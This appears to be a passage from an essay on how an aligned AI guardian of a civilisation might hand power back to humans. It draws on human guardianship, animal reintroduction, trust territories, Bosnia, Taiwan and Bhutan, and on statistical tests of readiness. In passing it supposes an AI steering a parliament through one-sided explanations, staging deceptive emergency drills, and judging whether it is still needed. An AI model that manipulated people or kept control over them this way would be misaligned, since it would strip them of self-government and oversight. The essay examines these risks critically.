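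A court can restore a person's rights if they have regained the ability to make decisions, now have enough help to decide without a guardian, or turn out not to meet the legal test for having one.

Adults under legal guardianship seldom regain independence. A study of four US states by the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, found only 275 terminations in three years, or about 23 a year per state. The association's *Report to the House of Delegates* roughly estimates that there are 1.5 million guardianships nationwide. Records are too poor to calculate a rate from these numbers. A low rate would also be hard to interpret, because many wards are old people with dementia, who will not recover, while others might manage well alone but never get a hearing.

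It is hard for a ward to get a lawyer. Only twelve states guarantee a court-appointed lawyer to someone who wants to end a guardianship, and few wards can pay for their own. Lawyers may also hesitate to take the case, because a client whom a court has found unable to make decisions may not be able to hire them. Pollock and Rusciano (2020) add in *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases* that guardians don't always tell the court when a ward no longer needs them, though they are supposed to.

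The person asking for restoration usually has to prove that the ward has capacity. Seven states require evidence that this is more likely than not, while eight require "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard. Under a model law that two states follow on this point, the ward needs only enough evidence to make a plausible case. Whoever wants the guardianship to continue must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the ward still needs it.

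The same facts can lead to different outcomes under these rules. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a woman can manage her own affairs, and treats 75 per cent as clear and convincing. Her guardianship would end under the "more likely than not" rule but continue under the "clear and convincing" rule. Under the model law it would end even if the judge put her chances at only 40 per cent, because a 60 per cent chance that she needs a guardian is not clear and convincing proof. Likewise, a civilisation would remain under guardianship much longer if it had to prove that it was fit to govern itself than if its guardian had to prove that the civilisation was unfit.

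A ward may also have little evidence that they can make their own decisions. Courts rely mostly on a clinician's report and on how the person comes across in the courtroom, though some also hear from friends, relatives and carers. The most convincing evidence would be a record of sensible decisions, such as paying bills on time or keeping a job for a year. Most guardianships take away every legal right at once, so the ward has had no chance to build such a record. Someone who was capable when the guardianship began may also get worse at making decisions after ten years without practice, and the guardian can then cite that decline as a reason to continue the guardianship.

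A guardian with good intentions may still oppose restoring a person's independence. Wood and Pogach say that some guardians oppose restoration for financial reasons and others because they fear that somebody will exploit the person. An aligned AI would not have the first motive, but it could still have the second. The National Guardianship Association's professional standards address the second by requiring a guardian to seek to end or limit the guardianship when the person has regained ability, and also when the person merely wants to challenge it. A guardian that followed this rule would have to bring the case even if it expected and hoped to lose.

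One of Wood and Pogach's cases resembles the emergency guardianship that never ends. A woman in her thirties in Washington, DC, had a medical crisis and couldn't consent to life-saving treatment, so a court made a relative her guardian. She recovered enough to move to a nursing home, which she wanted to leave. The emergency was over and she seemed able to live in the community, but her guardian would not help plan the move. She eventually won her rights back with the help of a lawyer from a disability rights organisation.

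Other wards have regained their rights through supported decision-making, in which helpers explain the choices and the person decides. Jamie Beck, a 27-year-old in Indiana, showed that with a formal support agreement and other services she no longer met the state's definition of incompetent. In June 2018 a judge in Washington ended an older woman's guardianship on similar grounds. Each case was the first of its kind in its jurisdiction. Neither woman had to show that she could manage alone. Nearly everyone gets help with decisions, for example from a doctor about their health or an accountant about their taxes.

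Wood and Pogach present these cases as pioneering, and determined lawyers helped win all of them. The cases show that some wards can manage with support, but not how many could or how well their decisions turned out. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, is still collecting basic information on how guardianship cases proceed.

Supported decision-making would also be harder to recognise in a civilisation advised by its former guardian. A judge can question Jamie Beck and her human helpers separately. If an AI explained every choice to a parliament that had no other source of advice, the parliament might approve whichever option the explanation made look best. Its members would need enough knowledge or independent advisers to disagree with the AI sometimes.

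### Animals released from captivity

Most captive-bred animals have never had the skills they need in the wild, so they are more like a protected people's great-grandchildren than its first generation. *The effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores* (Jule, Leaver and Lea, 2008) reviewed 45 carnivore releases around the world. About 32 per cent of captive-born animals survived, compared with 53 per cent of animals caught in the wild and moved.

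Captivity explains only part of those deaths, because 47% of carnivores that grew up in the wild also died, compared with 68% of those born in captivity. Release into an unfamiliar place is dangerous even for a competent animal. The two groups also included different species released in different places, so upbringing may not account for the whole 21-point gap.

*Captive carnivores not up to wild living* (2008) reports that most of the deaths among released animals were related to human activities. *Most Captive-Born Predators Die If Released* (Owen, 2008) quotes Kristen Jule, who blamed poor hunting skills and a lack of fear of humans. The animals lacked this fear because they had been treated well. Keepers had fed them all their lives, so they had no reason to expect anything worse from other people. A civilisation that had known only an aligned guardian might similarly trust a clever demagogue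 or another AI.

Conservationists try to make up for experience that captive animals have missed. Swaisgood (2010), in *The conservation-welfare nexus in reintroduction programmes*, recommends changing captive environments to prepare animals for the wild and making the period after release easier. In a 2007 experiment, Debra Shier and Donald Owings showed captive-born young prairie dogs predators such as a ferret and a snake before releasing them. Some were trained alongside an adult that had lived in the wild, and others without one. A year after release, more of those trained with an adult were alive than of those trained without one, and they had survived about as well as young raised in the wild.

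If released animals live long enough to breed, captivity may affect their young much less than it affected them, because the young grow up in the wild. In the studies that Conservation Evidence summarises, captive-bred gazelles, dormice and oryx reproduced after release, and captive-born chamois in Italy had about as many young as chamois moved from the wild.

Some losses are hereditary, though. Animals that cope well with captivity tend to leave more offspring there, so the population slowly adapts to it. *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs* (Williams and Hoffman, 2009) reviews ways to slow this. Training may not be enough for animals that have inherited tameness, and the population might have to evolve the lost traits again.

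### The feral mink

The American mink is the best-known case of a population that seems to have regained the brain size it lost in captivity. Fur farmers have bred mink since the 1920s, and escaped or released mink have established themselves across much of Europe. In *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023) compared 292 skulls from wild mink in North America and from farmed and feral mink in Poland. They filled the skulls with tiny steel beads to estimate braincase volume, then divided it by the cube of skull length to allow for body size.

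By this measure, farmed male mink had braincases 23 per cent smaller than those of wild males, and farmed females 29 per cent smaller than those of wild females. After more than 40 generations in the wild, feral mink had braincases only 7 and 8 per cent smaller. The table gives the figures as percentages of those for wild mink. The first two columns of numbers were calculated for this report from the reported skull lengths and volumes.

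| Mink | Skull length | Braincase volume | Braincase volume relative to body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed males | 115 | 114 | 77 |
| Feral males | 107 | 114 | 93 |
| Farmed females | 117 | 117 | 71 |
| Feral females | 107 | 113 | 92 |

The farmed mink had larger braincases than wild mink. Farmers had bred them for big pelts, and their bodies had grown faster than their brains. After the mink went feral, their bodies shrank while their braincases stayed about the same size, as Pohle and colleagues point out. "Regained brain size" is therefore slightly misleading, since the braincases grew only relative to the bodies. The skulls don't show that mink lost any ability on the farm or regained one in the wild.

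In most species studied, feral animals keep the small brains of their domestic ancestors. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review, suggests that they may have had too little time or too little genetic variety to regain larger ones. It points to dingoes, which have lived wild for thousands of years and have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size. Pigs on Sardinia have regained larger brains and denser nerve cells in the regions that handle smell, according to Pohle and colleagues, but lack some of the proteins behind a wild boar's sense of smell. Captive breeding doesn't always shrink the brain. *The endangered brain* reports no reduction in dunnarts, small Australian marsupials, after two to seven generations in a colony that seems to have given them plenty to do.

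Brain size may not matter very much for regaining independence. Feral pigs live successfully in Australia, and *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* traces them to pigs that arrived in the nineteenth century. Whatever domestication did to their ancestors, they could still survive and breed without a farmer. Independence can evidently return long before all traces of captivity disappear, even if they never do.

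For people, 40 generations would take about 1,000 years. A few centuries of guardianship would be too short for much hereditary change unless someone designed the children or chose which people had them, as breeders in effect did with mink. Natural selection restored the mink because animals that couldn't cope died or failed to breed. That would be unacceptable for people, and an aligned guardian could not stand back for 1,000 years while it happened. Prairie-dog training is a much more attractive model, but it needed an adult that already knew how to live in the wild.

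### Joining others who already live independently

Nearly all children, adults under guardianship and captive-bred animals that regain independence can rely on others who already live independently, but a civilisation leaving an AI's guardianship would have no such help. A young person who leaves home joins adults who already know how to rent a flat, hold a job and complain to the council. Someone whose guardianship ends returns to a society with working banks and clinics. In both cases, other people can teach the newcomer, notice when something is going badly and help before it becomes a disaster.

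Independent people also decide whether someone is ready to regain independence. A judge who restores a woman's rights isn't under guardianship and has met many adults who manage their own affairs, so the judge has some idea of ordinary competence. A civilisation that had lived under a guardian for 300 years would have no self-governing civilisation to compare itself with. The guardian might be the only one able to assess it, and might compare its ability to govern with the guardian's own, which would be far better.

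Feral mink look like an exception, but their independence was easier to regain than a civilisation's would be. The first to escape in Europe, where the species isn't native, survived without wild mink to join. They could hunt partly by instinct, and each could feed itself without the others' cooperation, whereas people have to learn how to govern a country and work together to do it. Successful escapes are also more likely to be known, since any small groups that starved in their first winter left no population to study.

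Having no self-governing peers to learn from would not make self-government impossible, since the first peoples to govern themselves had none either. But they took thousands of years to learn, and their worst failures did not threaten everybody. A civilisation that took over from its guardian might have less room for error, because technology would be far more dangerous. Unless the guardian stayed to teach, the civilisation would have to learn from records and from any members who had been allowed to practise governing.

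## Peoples placed under guardians and later released

Whole peoples have also come out of guardianship. Besides needing personal skills, they had to settle who would make their laws. Jesuit missionaries governed the Guaraní, an indigenous people of what are now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. After the Second World War, the United Nations supervised eleven trust territories that its member states ran. In Bosnia, a foreign official called the High Representative can overrule elected governments. The Chinese Nationalist Party ruled Taiwan after promising a short period of "political tutelage", and Bhutan's kings held power until one of them insisted on elections.

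| Case | Length of guardianship | Self-rule before | Who decided to end it | How power returned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaraní missions | About 160 years | Small communities under chiefs | The king of Spain | Mostly to royal officials, partly to Guaraní councils | Mission population fell by almost half in 34 years |
| UN trust territories | 10 to 47 years, mostly after earlier colonial rule | Varied widely | Governing states, the UN and local movements | Independence or union with a neighbour | Anything from lasting democracy to genocide |
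| Bosnia | Since 1997 | One free election, then war | Nobody yet | It has not fully returned | Regular elections and frequent deadlock |
| Taiwan | 1945 to 1996 | Limited local elections under Japan | Party leaders under pressure | In stages, from county offices to the presidency | Lasting democracy |
| Bhutan | 1907 to 2008 | Villages ran many of their own affairs | The king | In stages, then by a general election | A new governing party at every later election |

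### The Guaraní after the Jesuits

The Jesuits founded their first Guaraní mission in 1609 and eventually ran thirty. Vizcarra (2017), reviewing the historian Julia Sarreal's book on the missions, writes that the Guaraní joined to rebuild communities that epidemics, enslavement and forced labour had broken up. The missionaries taught children to read and write and adults to carve, build and embroider, and they oversaw nearly everything else.

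Guaraní chiefs and town councils continued under the Jesuits, but some chiefs had little to do. *Caciques as placeholders in the Guaraní missions of eighteenth century Paraguay* argues that the Jesuits replaced a flexible way of choosing chiefs with strict inheritance from father to eldest son. Because inheritance ignored ability, some chiefs were just names under which the missions organised their people.

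In 1767 Spain expelled the Jesuits from its empire after political fights in Europe that had little to do with whether the Guaraní were ready to govern themselves. Soldiers removed 78 missionaries, and the Crown appointed an administrator for each mission, so the Guaraní mainly exchanged one guardian for another. The governor of Buenos Aires did, however, order that Guaraní leaders share in management. *Separating the Secular from the Religious* (Sarreal, 2012) finds that they became more active, though perhaps less than the governor had intended. The new power also divided them. *A House Divided against Itself Cannot Stand* (Sarreal, 2013) describes how council members gained influence, chiefs quarreled with them and with each other, and many chiefs left.

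The missions' population fell from 88,796 in 1767 to 45,637 in 1801, according to Jackson (2008), *The Post-Jesuit Expulsion Population of the Paraguay Missions, 1768-1803*. Sarreal (2014), *The Guaraní and Their Missions*, reports that the mission economy was insolvent by 1800. There are several reasons to doubt that this decline shows that people who have lived under a guardian for 160 years cannot manage without one, although it looks like good evidence.

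The population had already fallen by 37 per cent under the Jesuits, from a peak of 141,182 in 1732, largely because of epidemics and famine. Many of the later losses were departures. Skilled Guaraní easily found work elsewhere, and some migrants had founded the town of Las Víboras, in what is now Uruguay, without any Jesuits. About 1,500 people lived there in 1800. Conditions in the missions had also got worse. The missions lost their subsidies and trading privileges while, as Caletti Garciadiego (2015) notes in another review of Sarreal's book, salary costs rose by 133 per cent.

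Historians disagree about how dependent the Guaraní were under the Jesuits. Sarreal thinks they relied on food and goods from communal production, then became more self-sufficient after the Jesuits left. Jackson (2019), in *A Population History of the Missions of the Jesuit Province of Paraquaria*, replies that this view rests on a single Jesuit report from 1743 and on accounts from years of drought and epidemic. He says families usually owed the mission three days' work a week and farmed their own plots on the others. Neither account supports the idea that economic dependence was permanent, since Jackson's implies that the Guaraní never lost the ability to feed themselves, and Sarreal's that they regained much of it within a generation.

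Some benefits of the missions seem to have outlasted them by centuries. Valencia Caicedo (2017), in *The Mission*, compared municipalities at different distances from the old sites and found that those nearby had about 15 per cent more schooling (0.7 of a year) and about 10 per cent higher incomes. He found no such benefit near missions that the Jesuits had abandoned before 1659, or near Franciscan missions, which put less emphasis on education. This suggests that teaching made the difference, rather than the choice of good sites. The published version (Valencia Caicedo, 2019) puts the gain in education at 10 to 15 per cent.

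These figures describe everyone who now lives near the missions, whether or not their ancestors were Guaraní. They also measure schooling and income, and people can have plenty of both without governing themselves. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay absorbed the territory, and armies sacked many of the mission towns in the early nineteenth century. The crafts and the habit of schooling survived, but the Guaraní councils did not become a government.

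### Trust territories and the argument over readiness

In 1945, 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers, according to the United Nations (2020). Eleven of these territories entered the new trusteeship system. One state governed each territory, and a Trusteeship Council read that state's reports, examined petitions from the inhabitants and sent missions to inspect the territory. The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* gives the aim as progress "towards self-government and independence". The guardians therefore had a duty to prepare the inhabitants to govern themselves and a council to check on them, which colonial governments elsewhere mostly lacked.

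Trusteeship agreements usually had no deadline, and by 1960 many governments had lost patience with the idea of preparing territories for independence. On 14 December that year the General Assembly passed Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to 0, with 9 abstentions. It declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence", and called for immediate steps to transfer all powers without conditions. Forty-three African and Asian states sponsored it, including Cameroon, Togo and Somalia, which had been trust territories until that year.

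The United Nations yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records the objections raised in the debate. Britain pointed out that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 people each, who had to think carefully about their future. Australia described the tremendous physical difficulties of governing New Guinea. The United States said that ending the old system was not enough without planning for what would replace it. The Assembly refused to set a date, rejecting by 47 votes to 29 a Soviet proposal that every colony be independent by the end of 1961.

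The demand for a transfer without conditions leaves little room for even an honest colonial power to wait, although the word "pretext" could be read narrowly as forbidding only dishonest excuses. The sponsors had good reason to leave so little room. The states that judged whether colonies were ready also gained from keeping them, so nobody could rely on their judgement. An aligned AI would not have that motive, but it could still be wrong, and a rule against waiting would also protect people from its honest mistakes.

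Countries fared very differently after independence. Western Samoa and Rwanda were both former German colonies that came under trusteeship in 1946 and became independent in 1962. Samoan villages had kept their own councils of family chiefs throughout foreign rule, and at first only these chiefs could vote for most seats in parliament. All adults got the vote in 1990. Samoa has held elections since independence, and in 2021 a party that had governed for nearly four decades lost an election and left office after a dispute.

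Belgium governed Rwanda through chiefs from the Tutsi minority and issued identity cards that recorded each person's ethnic group. Shortly before independence, it switched its support to leaders of the Hutu majority. Massacres followed in the 1960s, and a genocide took place in 1994. Rwanda and Samoa had the same formal preparation for the same length of time, which suggests that how a guardian treats a people's institutions matters more than how long it stays. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

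Italian Somaliland was the exception in having a fixed deadline. The United Nations gave Italy ten years to prepare it, and it became independent on time in 1960 as part of Somalia. For a while this seemed to work. Somalia held competitive elections, and in 1967 its president stepped down peacefully after losing re-election, which was then very rare in Africa. But the army seized power in 1969, and the state collapsed in 1991. Ten years may have been too short, but a later date would not have removed Somalia's disputed borders, deep clan rivalries or supply of foreign arms.

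Palau, a group of Pacific islands under American administration, waited longest. Over a decade of votes, an agreement with the United States repeatedly fell short of the 75 per cent approval that Palau's constitution required. Voters lowered the requirement in 1992. According to *Palau Compact implementation urged*, 68 per cent voted in favour in November 1993. Palau became independent the next year, and the Trusteeship Council, which had no territories left, suspended its work. Under the agreement, Palau governs itself while the United States, its former guardian, remains responsible for its defence.

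### Bosnia's High Representative

Bosnia held its first free multi-party elections in 1990, as part of Yugoslavia, and was at war from 1992 to 1995. The peace agreement created a High Representative, who was to help the parties carry it out but at first could not impose anything. Wartime leaders obstructed the settlement and kept refugees from going home. In December 1997, at a meeting in Bonn, the governments overseeing the peace let the High Representative impose laws and dismiss officials, which became known as the Bonn powers.

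*Travails of the European Raj* (Knaus and Martin, 2003) is the best-known attack on the High Representatives' powers in Bosnia. Knaus and Martin accept that some coercion was necessary at first, for example to stop broadcasts that incited violence. But the powers had no limits, and no independent body reviewed their use. High Representatives used them 31 times in 1998 and 153 times in 2002, when the country was far more peaceful. By then the targets included tax collection and corruption. Each time Bosnia met one goal, foreign officials found another reason why it was not yet fit to govern itself. Knaus and Martin compare this to British rule in India, which Mill had defended.

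The treatment of judges shows how the standard could shift. In 2000 the High Representative set up a system to investigate complaints against judges and prosecutors, which led to only six dismissals nationwide. Perhaps few judges and prosecutors were corrupt, or perhaps citizens were afraid to complain. The High Representative's office concluded that the method had failed and ordered all judges and prosecutors to resign and reapply. Even those who had been promised their posts for life after an earlier review now had to prove they were fit.

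Knaus and Martin also argue that the High Representative's powers made politicians used to leaving hard decisions to others. In 2000 the High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, told an audience in Vienna that Bosnians must solve their own problems, saying "We cannot do it for them". That November a coalition less tied to the nationalist parties won an election with open foreign encouragement. The next day Petritsch imposed ten laws. Important parties in the coalition then said they would form a government only if his office took charge of some of the most controversial social and economic questions.

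A Bosnian party that can get an unpopular reform without taking the blame for it has good reason to hold back, however skilled its members are. This is an example of the Samaritan's dilemma, and it doesn't show that the politicians had become incapable. The remedy would then be to take away that option, and more training would do little good. Bosnia's constitution is another likely cause of deadlock. It divides the country into two largely separate halves and lets representatives of three ethnic groups block decisions, so even very able politicians might get little done.

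Some replies to the article defended the intervention. *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj* (Perry, 2003) suggests that most Bosnians tacitly agreed with the imposed laws and dismissals, because they hardly protested. That may be true, but people who had learned to rely on the High Representative would not have protested either. *Far From Raj* (Bieber, 2003) argues that the High Representative should instead start and assist reforms that Bosnians carry out themselves. An article from the Belfer Center sided with the critics after Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed 60 elected politicians in one day in June 2004.

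The governments overseeing the peace in Bosnia decided in 2006 to close the High Representative's office the following year. They postponed the closure, and in 2008 replaced the date with a list of objectives and conditions. High Representatives mostly used their powers much less in those years, and big reforms stalled. This doesn't reliably show what Bosnia's politicians would do if the office closed for good, though its supporters could cite it as proof that Bosnia still needed the office. Politicians who expected the powers to come back had little reason to compromise.

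By June 2026 the latest High Representative, Christian Schmidt, had resigned, and Europe and the United States could not agree on a successor, as Meiborg (2026) reported in *Hoher Repräsentant für Bosnien*. France, Germany and Britain rejected the American favourite, according to Rathfelder (2026) in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt*. Katić found in *Ukidanje, selidba ili podrška?* that Bosnian parties were divided too, as some wanted to abolish the office, some wanted to move it to Brussels and some supported it. Petritsch by now also questioned whether the office should exist, as Ferstl (2026) reported in *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?*.

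Schmidt said his departure would change little in the office's work, according to Oslobođenje's *Schmidt poručio* (2026). Dnevni avaz's *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH* (1 July 2026) reported his view that the next High Representative must keep the same powers until local politicians show that they are ready to pass national laws. He credited the powers with stopping separatist moves in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of Bosnia and Herzegovina. If he is right, the powers still prevent a serious danger. But politicians can more easily put off meeting his condition for ending the powers while they exist.

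### Tutelage in Taiwan

Sun Yat-sen, who founded the Chinese Nationalist Party, believed that centuries of imperial rule had left the Chinese without practice in self-government. He proposed three stages, in which an army would unify the country, the party would train the people, and the people would then govern themselves under a constitution. An early version of the plan allowed three years for the first stage and six for the second.

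In his *Fundamentals of National Reconstruction* (1924), Sun replaced the dates with a definite test of readiness. A county would pass once it had counted its population, surveyed its land, organised a police force and built roads, and once its people had learned to vote, dismiss officials, and propose and decide on laws. When more than half of the provinces had reached this stage in all their counties, a national assembly would adopt a constitution.

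The Kuomintang began the period of tutelage in 1928 and planned to finish by 1935. War with Japan broke out in 1937, before the party had finished, and a constitution took effect only in December 1947. Within five months the national assembly had overridden important parts of it with "temporary provisions" for the civil war against the communists, which lasted until 1991. Each delay had a reason, and several of the emergencies were real, but people went without full self-government for more than six decades under a programme that should have taken six years.

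By then the party governed only Taiwan and some smaller islands. Taiwan had been a Japanese colony until 1945, and Japan had allowed a few local elections in which only men who paid enough tax could vote. Japan had also surveyed the land, counted the population, built roads and created a police force. Taiwan had therefore passed most of Sun's administrative tests before its tutelage began, but this did not shorten it. The Nationalists were also far from benevolent. In 1947 their troops killed thousands of people after protests, and martial law lasted from 1949 to 1987.

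In Taiwan, the Nationalists let people elect county and town governments from 1950. Independents could run but could not form a party. Shelley Rigger, in *Politics in Taiwan* (1999), argues that these elections helped prepare Taiwan for democracy. Politicians learned to campaign and voters got used to choosing, long before the presidency was open to competition. In 1986 dissidents founded an opposition party illegally, and President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to suppress it. Voters elected a whole new legislature in 1992 and a president in 1996. In 2000 the Nationalists lost the presidential election and handed over the office.

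A defender of tutelage could call Taiwan a success, since it became educated and prosperous under Nationalist rule and its democracy has lasted. But Chiang Ching-kuo opened up the political system when he faced a growing opposition at home and Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations and formal recognition by the United States, not because the people had been judged ready for self-government. The local elections are the best evidence for gradual preparation, because they gave people real offices to win and lose, but it is hard to see why that preparation needed almost half a century.

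### Bhutan's reluctant voters

Bhutan, a small Himalayan kingdom, is the closest example of a guardian who wanted to leave. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck took the throne in 1972 with great power and gave it away in stages. He created elected committees to plan development, first in the districts and then, in 1991, in groups of villages. In 1998 he handed daily government to ministers approved by the national assembly. In 2001 he ordered work to begin on a constitution.

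When the king and his son toured the country to discuss the draft constitution, many people told them that they preferred royal government. Their preference was reasonable, because schools, clinics and roads had spread under the monarchy, and they could see corruption and disorder in some nearby democracies. The king replied that a monarch gets the job by birth, not merit, and that the country could not count on always having a good one. He abdicated in favour of his son in 2006.

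In 2007 officials in Bhutan held a practice election between four invented parties named after colours. The yellow party, which had the king's colour and stood for traditional values, won 46 of 47 seats. In the real election in March 2008, about four-fifths of voters turned out, and one of the two parties, both strongly royalist, won 45 of the 47 seats. The governing party lost each of the next three elections, in 2013, in 2018 and in the one that ended in January 2024, and left office peacefully each time, though the 2008 result could easily have led to a one-party state.

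The constitution also gave people some power over their former guardian. A king must retire at 65, and three-quarters of parliament can vote to hold a referendum on removing him earlier. Nobody has tried to remove a king this way, and the monarchy is still so popular that it is hard to tell how well the process would work.

Bhutan is good evidence that a people can take up self-government without first wanting it. The king acted on his own view of the people's good and was apparently right, whereas a guardian that followed their wishes would have stayed in power. But Bhutan has well under a million people, had generous foreign aid and kept its king as a trusted figure in reserve. The king's benevolence also had limits. In the early 1990s, more than 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were driven out under his rule, and most of them had no part in the country's elections.

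### Colonial rule and later democracy

Five cases are too few to show whether a longer guardianship prepares people better. Former colonies provide a much larger sample. Ola Olsson (2009), in *On the Democratic Legacy of Colonialism*, found that colonies ruled for longer tended to be more democratic later, though this result came mainly from British colonies and from places colonised after 1850. Michael Bernhard, Christopher Reenock and Timothy Nordstrom (2004), in *The Legacy of Western Overseas Colonialism on Democratic Survival*, studied democracies between 1951 and 1995 and found that those in former British colonies were more likely to survive.

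These results don't show that being governed by others teaches people to govern, though Mill might have welcomed them. Many of the places that Britain held longest were small Caribbean islands, where democracy may be easier for other reasons. Some colonies also had long practice with elections before independence. Jamaica, for example, gave all adults the vote in 1944 and became independent in 1962, so its politicians had spent 18 years competing for office. Portugal, by contrast, had held parts of the Angolan coast since the 1570s and allowed very little political competition. When it left in 1975, Angola was already in a civil war.

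Alexander Lee and Jack Paine found in *British Colonialism and Democracy* (2019) that former British colonies were more democratic than other former colonies just after independence, but that the gap later shrank a great deal. If guardianship had given these peoples a lasting ability that the others lacked, the gap should have persisted. Perhaps the others learned by governing themselves, or copied countries where democracy was working.

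It also matters whom a colonial power governs through. Matthew Lange (2004), in *British Colonial Legacies and Political Development*, compared 33 former British colonies and found that those where Britain had relied more on local chiefs had worse government after independence. This suggests that leaving local rulers in place may not preserve a people's ability to govern itself. Britain often supported the chiefs against their own subjects, so the chiefs had less need to satisfy them. Samoa's chiefs may have been different because they depended on their families and villages.

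Schools may matter as much as political arrangements. Valencia Caicedo cites several studies that link Protestant missions, which emphasised reading, with later democracy and political participation. But missionaries did not settle at random, and may have chosen places that would have done well anyway.

### Whether release must wait for readiness

The Belgian Congo gives the best support for waiting. In 1955 the Belgian scholar Jef Van Bilsen proposed a thirty-year plan to prepare it for independence, and many Belgians thought that was much too fast. When Belgium left in 1960, the Congo had at most a few dozen university graduates and no Congolese army officers. Its soldiers mutinied within a week, and its richest province seceded within two weeks. More trained people would surely have helped.

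But Belgium had governed the Congo for 52 years by 1960, and the colony was unready largely because Belgium had kept Congolese people out of senior posts. Another 25 years would have helped only if Belgium had used them differently. Waiting for people to be ready makes sense when the guardian is helping them become ready. In Bosnia and under the Nationalists' tutelage, the guardian decided both what readiness meant and whether people had reached it, and the end date was repeatedly pushed back.

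None of the five guardians left because its people had passed a test of readiness. Spain removed the Jesuits for its own reasons, Taiwan's leaders gave way under pressure, and Bhutan's king went ahead although his people told him they weren't ready. These cases can't show how well a fair test would work, though some of the peoples governed themselves well without being tested first. Where release went best, people had usually been making some real decisions, in Samoan villages, Taiwanese counties or Bhutanese development committees. Bosnians had elections too, but their politicians could leave the hardest decisions to the High Representative.

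This pattern is only suggestive, because the cases are few and not a random sample. Taiwan and Bhutan are famous because they turned out well. A list of released peoples also omits those whose guardians never left, who might have done well or badly on their own.

Few of these guardians were benevolent, so their histories probably make release look harder in one respect than it would be after an aligned guardian. Many took land and labour, set groups against each other or killed their opponents, and this damage caused some of what went wrong after release. A good guardian would leave people healthier, richer and better educated, but perhaps also less used to resisting anyone. Many colonised peoples had built parties, unions and newspapers to get rid of their rulers, which gave them practice in politics that a contented people would lack.

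In other ways release was easier for these peoples. They could borrow constitutions, hire foreign judges, send students abroad and see which of their neighbours' policies worked, which a whole civilisation leaving an AI could not do. Most of their guardianships were also short enough that some people remembered life before them, or at least had grandparents who did.

Released peoples could also fail disastrously and still survive. The genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, yet the country still has a government, partly because refugees returned from neighbouring states and other countries sent aid. This history is therefore a fairly good reason to return control of schools, taxes and local government before people are fully ready. It is much less useful for decisions where one mistake could destroy a civilisation, because no guardian has ever had to hand those back.

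## How a guardianship could be designed to end

Before returning the most dangerous decisions to people, a guardian would want to know whether they could handle them safely. This would be hard to find out if the guardian had prevented every catastrophe for 200 years, because there would be no record of people avoiding one without it.

### Judging readiness when nothing has gone wrong

Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the rule of three to judge a risk that has not yet caused any harm. If nothing fails in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure in each trial is at most about 3/n. If that chance is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A larger risk would very probably have caused a failure by then. The statistician James Hanley described the rule in 1983, and *Probability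 of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

People would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that their risk of destroying their civilisation was below 1 per cent a decade, and the guardian would have to stand aside the whole time. Going 200 years without a disaster, the length of Goertzel's mandate, would rule out only risks above about 14 per cent a decade. Even a risk of 1 per cent a decade makes a disaster more likely than not within 1,000 years. A 90 per cent chance of lasting that long requires a risk of about 0.1 per cent a decade, which would take 30,000 years to show.

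Many peoples who deserved to pass would also fail. A people whose true risk of destroying itself was 0.1 per cent a decade, a tenth of what the first standard allows, would still have a 26 per cent chance of doing so during the 3,000-year test. In practice, a guardian that required this kind of proof would never leave.

The guardian could get some evidence of whether people can protect themselves, without waiting for a disaster, by counting how often it had to step in. It would learn more by stepping in late. If it stops a would-be poisoner at the first suspicious purchase, it never finds out whether the human police would have caught him. It could give the police every chance to catch him first, but only if it was sure that it could still act in time. The count would also make people look less capable than they would be alone, because people who expect rescue take fewer precautions.

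Drills could help more, because a disaster usually requires several safeguards to fail, and each can be tested separately. Suppose an engineered plague can spread only if people fail to notice it, fail to isolate it and fail to make a vaccine. People could run 90 drills, 30 for each step, in a few years. If all of them succeeded, that would put each failure rate below about 10 per cent. If the failures were also independent, all three would happen together in fewer than one outbreak in 1,000.

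But the failures probably wouldn't be independent, since a corrupt or panicking government is likely to fail at every step. If one government in fifty were that bad, at least 2 per cent of outbreaks would get through, and the guardian couldn't detect this from drills held under the other governments. People also behave differently when they know they are in a drill. The guardian could stage emergencies that people believed were real, but once they found out, they might treat a real emergency as another drill.

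Computer simulations could cover thousands of decades, but they would be only as accurate as the guardian's model of real people. Ordinary government provides better evidence in this respect, because the people and the consequences are real. A people that keeps its courts honest and repairs its failed reforms has habits that should also help it manage dangerous technology, though nobody knows how much.

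In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that analysts who have seen no failures should also use all their other information. They warn that a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions. After 20 clean decades, for example, someone who began by thinking every level of risk equally likely would estimate the risk at about 4.5 per cent a decade, a third of the cautious limit. On this approach, drills and everyday government would count as evidence. But if the guardian judged them to be worth 200 clean decades, people would still need 100 more to get the upper limit below 1 per cent. The test could fit within a human lifetime only if drills and everyday government supplied nearly all the evidence, and how much they are worth is largely a matter of judgement.

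The guardian knows the most about whether people are ready to govern themselves, but it might underestimate them in every review, and it would be judging whether it was still needed. The people themselves may be overconfident, or too comfortable to want the job. In one sensible arrangement, people would set the standard for each kind of decision in advance, and a jury of citizens would apply it after the guardian had presented the evidence on both sides. As in hearings to restore an adult's legal rights, much would depend on who had to prove their case. The principle in Resolution 1514, the UN declaration against delaying colonies' independence, would rule out any such test. Having no test is reasonable for schools and taxes, where a people can recover from a bad start. For the most dangerous decisions, the guardian can estimate the risk, but its greater knowledge gives it no special authority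 on the moral question of how much risk self-government is worth.

### A fixed date

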